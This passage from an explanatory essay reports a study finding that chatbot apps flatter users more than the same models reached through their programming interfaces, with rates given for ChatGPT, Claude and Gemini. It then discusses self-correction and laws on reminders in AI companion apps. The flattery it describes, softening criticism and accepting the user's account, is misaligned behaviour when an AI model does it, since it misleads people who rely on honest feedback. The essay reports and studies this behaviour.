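The finished product can also be more flattering than the model inside it. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes* combined four kinds of flattery, such as softening criticism and accepting the user's version of events, into one rate. That rate was higher in the chat app than through the programming interface for ChatGPT (81.6% against 63.6%), Claude (63.8% against 45.4%) and Gemini (57.4% against 47.1%), but not for DeepSeek. Companies often instruct their apps to be warm, which might explain the difference, but the study could not identify the cause.

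A company might gain from admitting its product's misses, since people trusted the chatbot Drew more when it corrected itself than when another source corrected it. But the product would have to be right often enough, which is unlikely for an app that predicts romance from birth charts. Users can also keep the record themselves in a notebook, and outsiders could build it from chat histories that people download, as Cheng and colleagues used for their usage report.

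Lawmakers have so far required simpler features. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires operators to remind users at least every three hours of continuous use that they are not talking to a human. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires a similar reminder every three hours for users known to be minors, along with a suggestion to take a break. In December 2025, Chinese regulators proposed reminding users to pause after two hours of continuous use.

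The American laws also require companies to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts, which may prevent much worse harm than a wrong prediction. But their timed reminders suit people who spend whole evenings with an AI companion. Someone who spends five minutes every night asking whether her ex will call would never see the reminder, and neither law requires the app to tell her whether last week's prediction came true.
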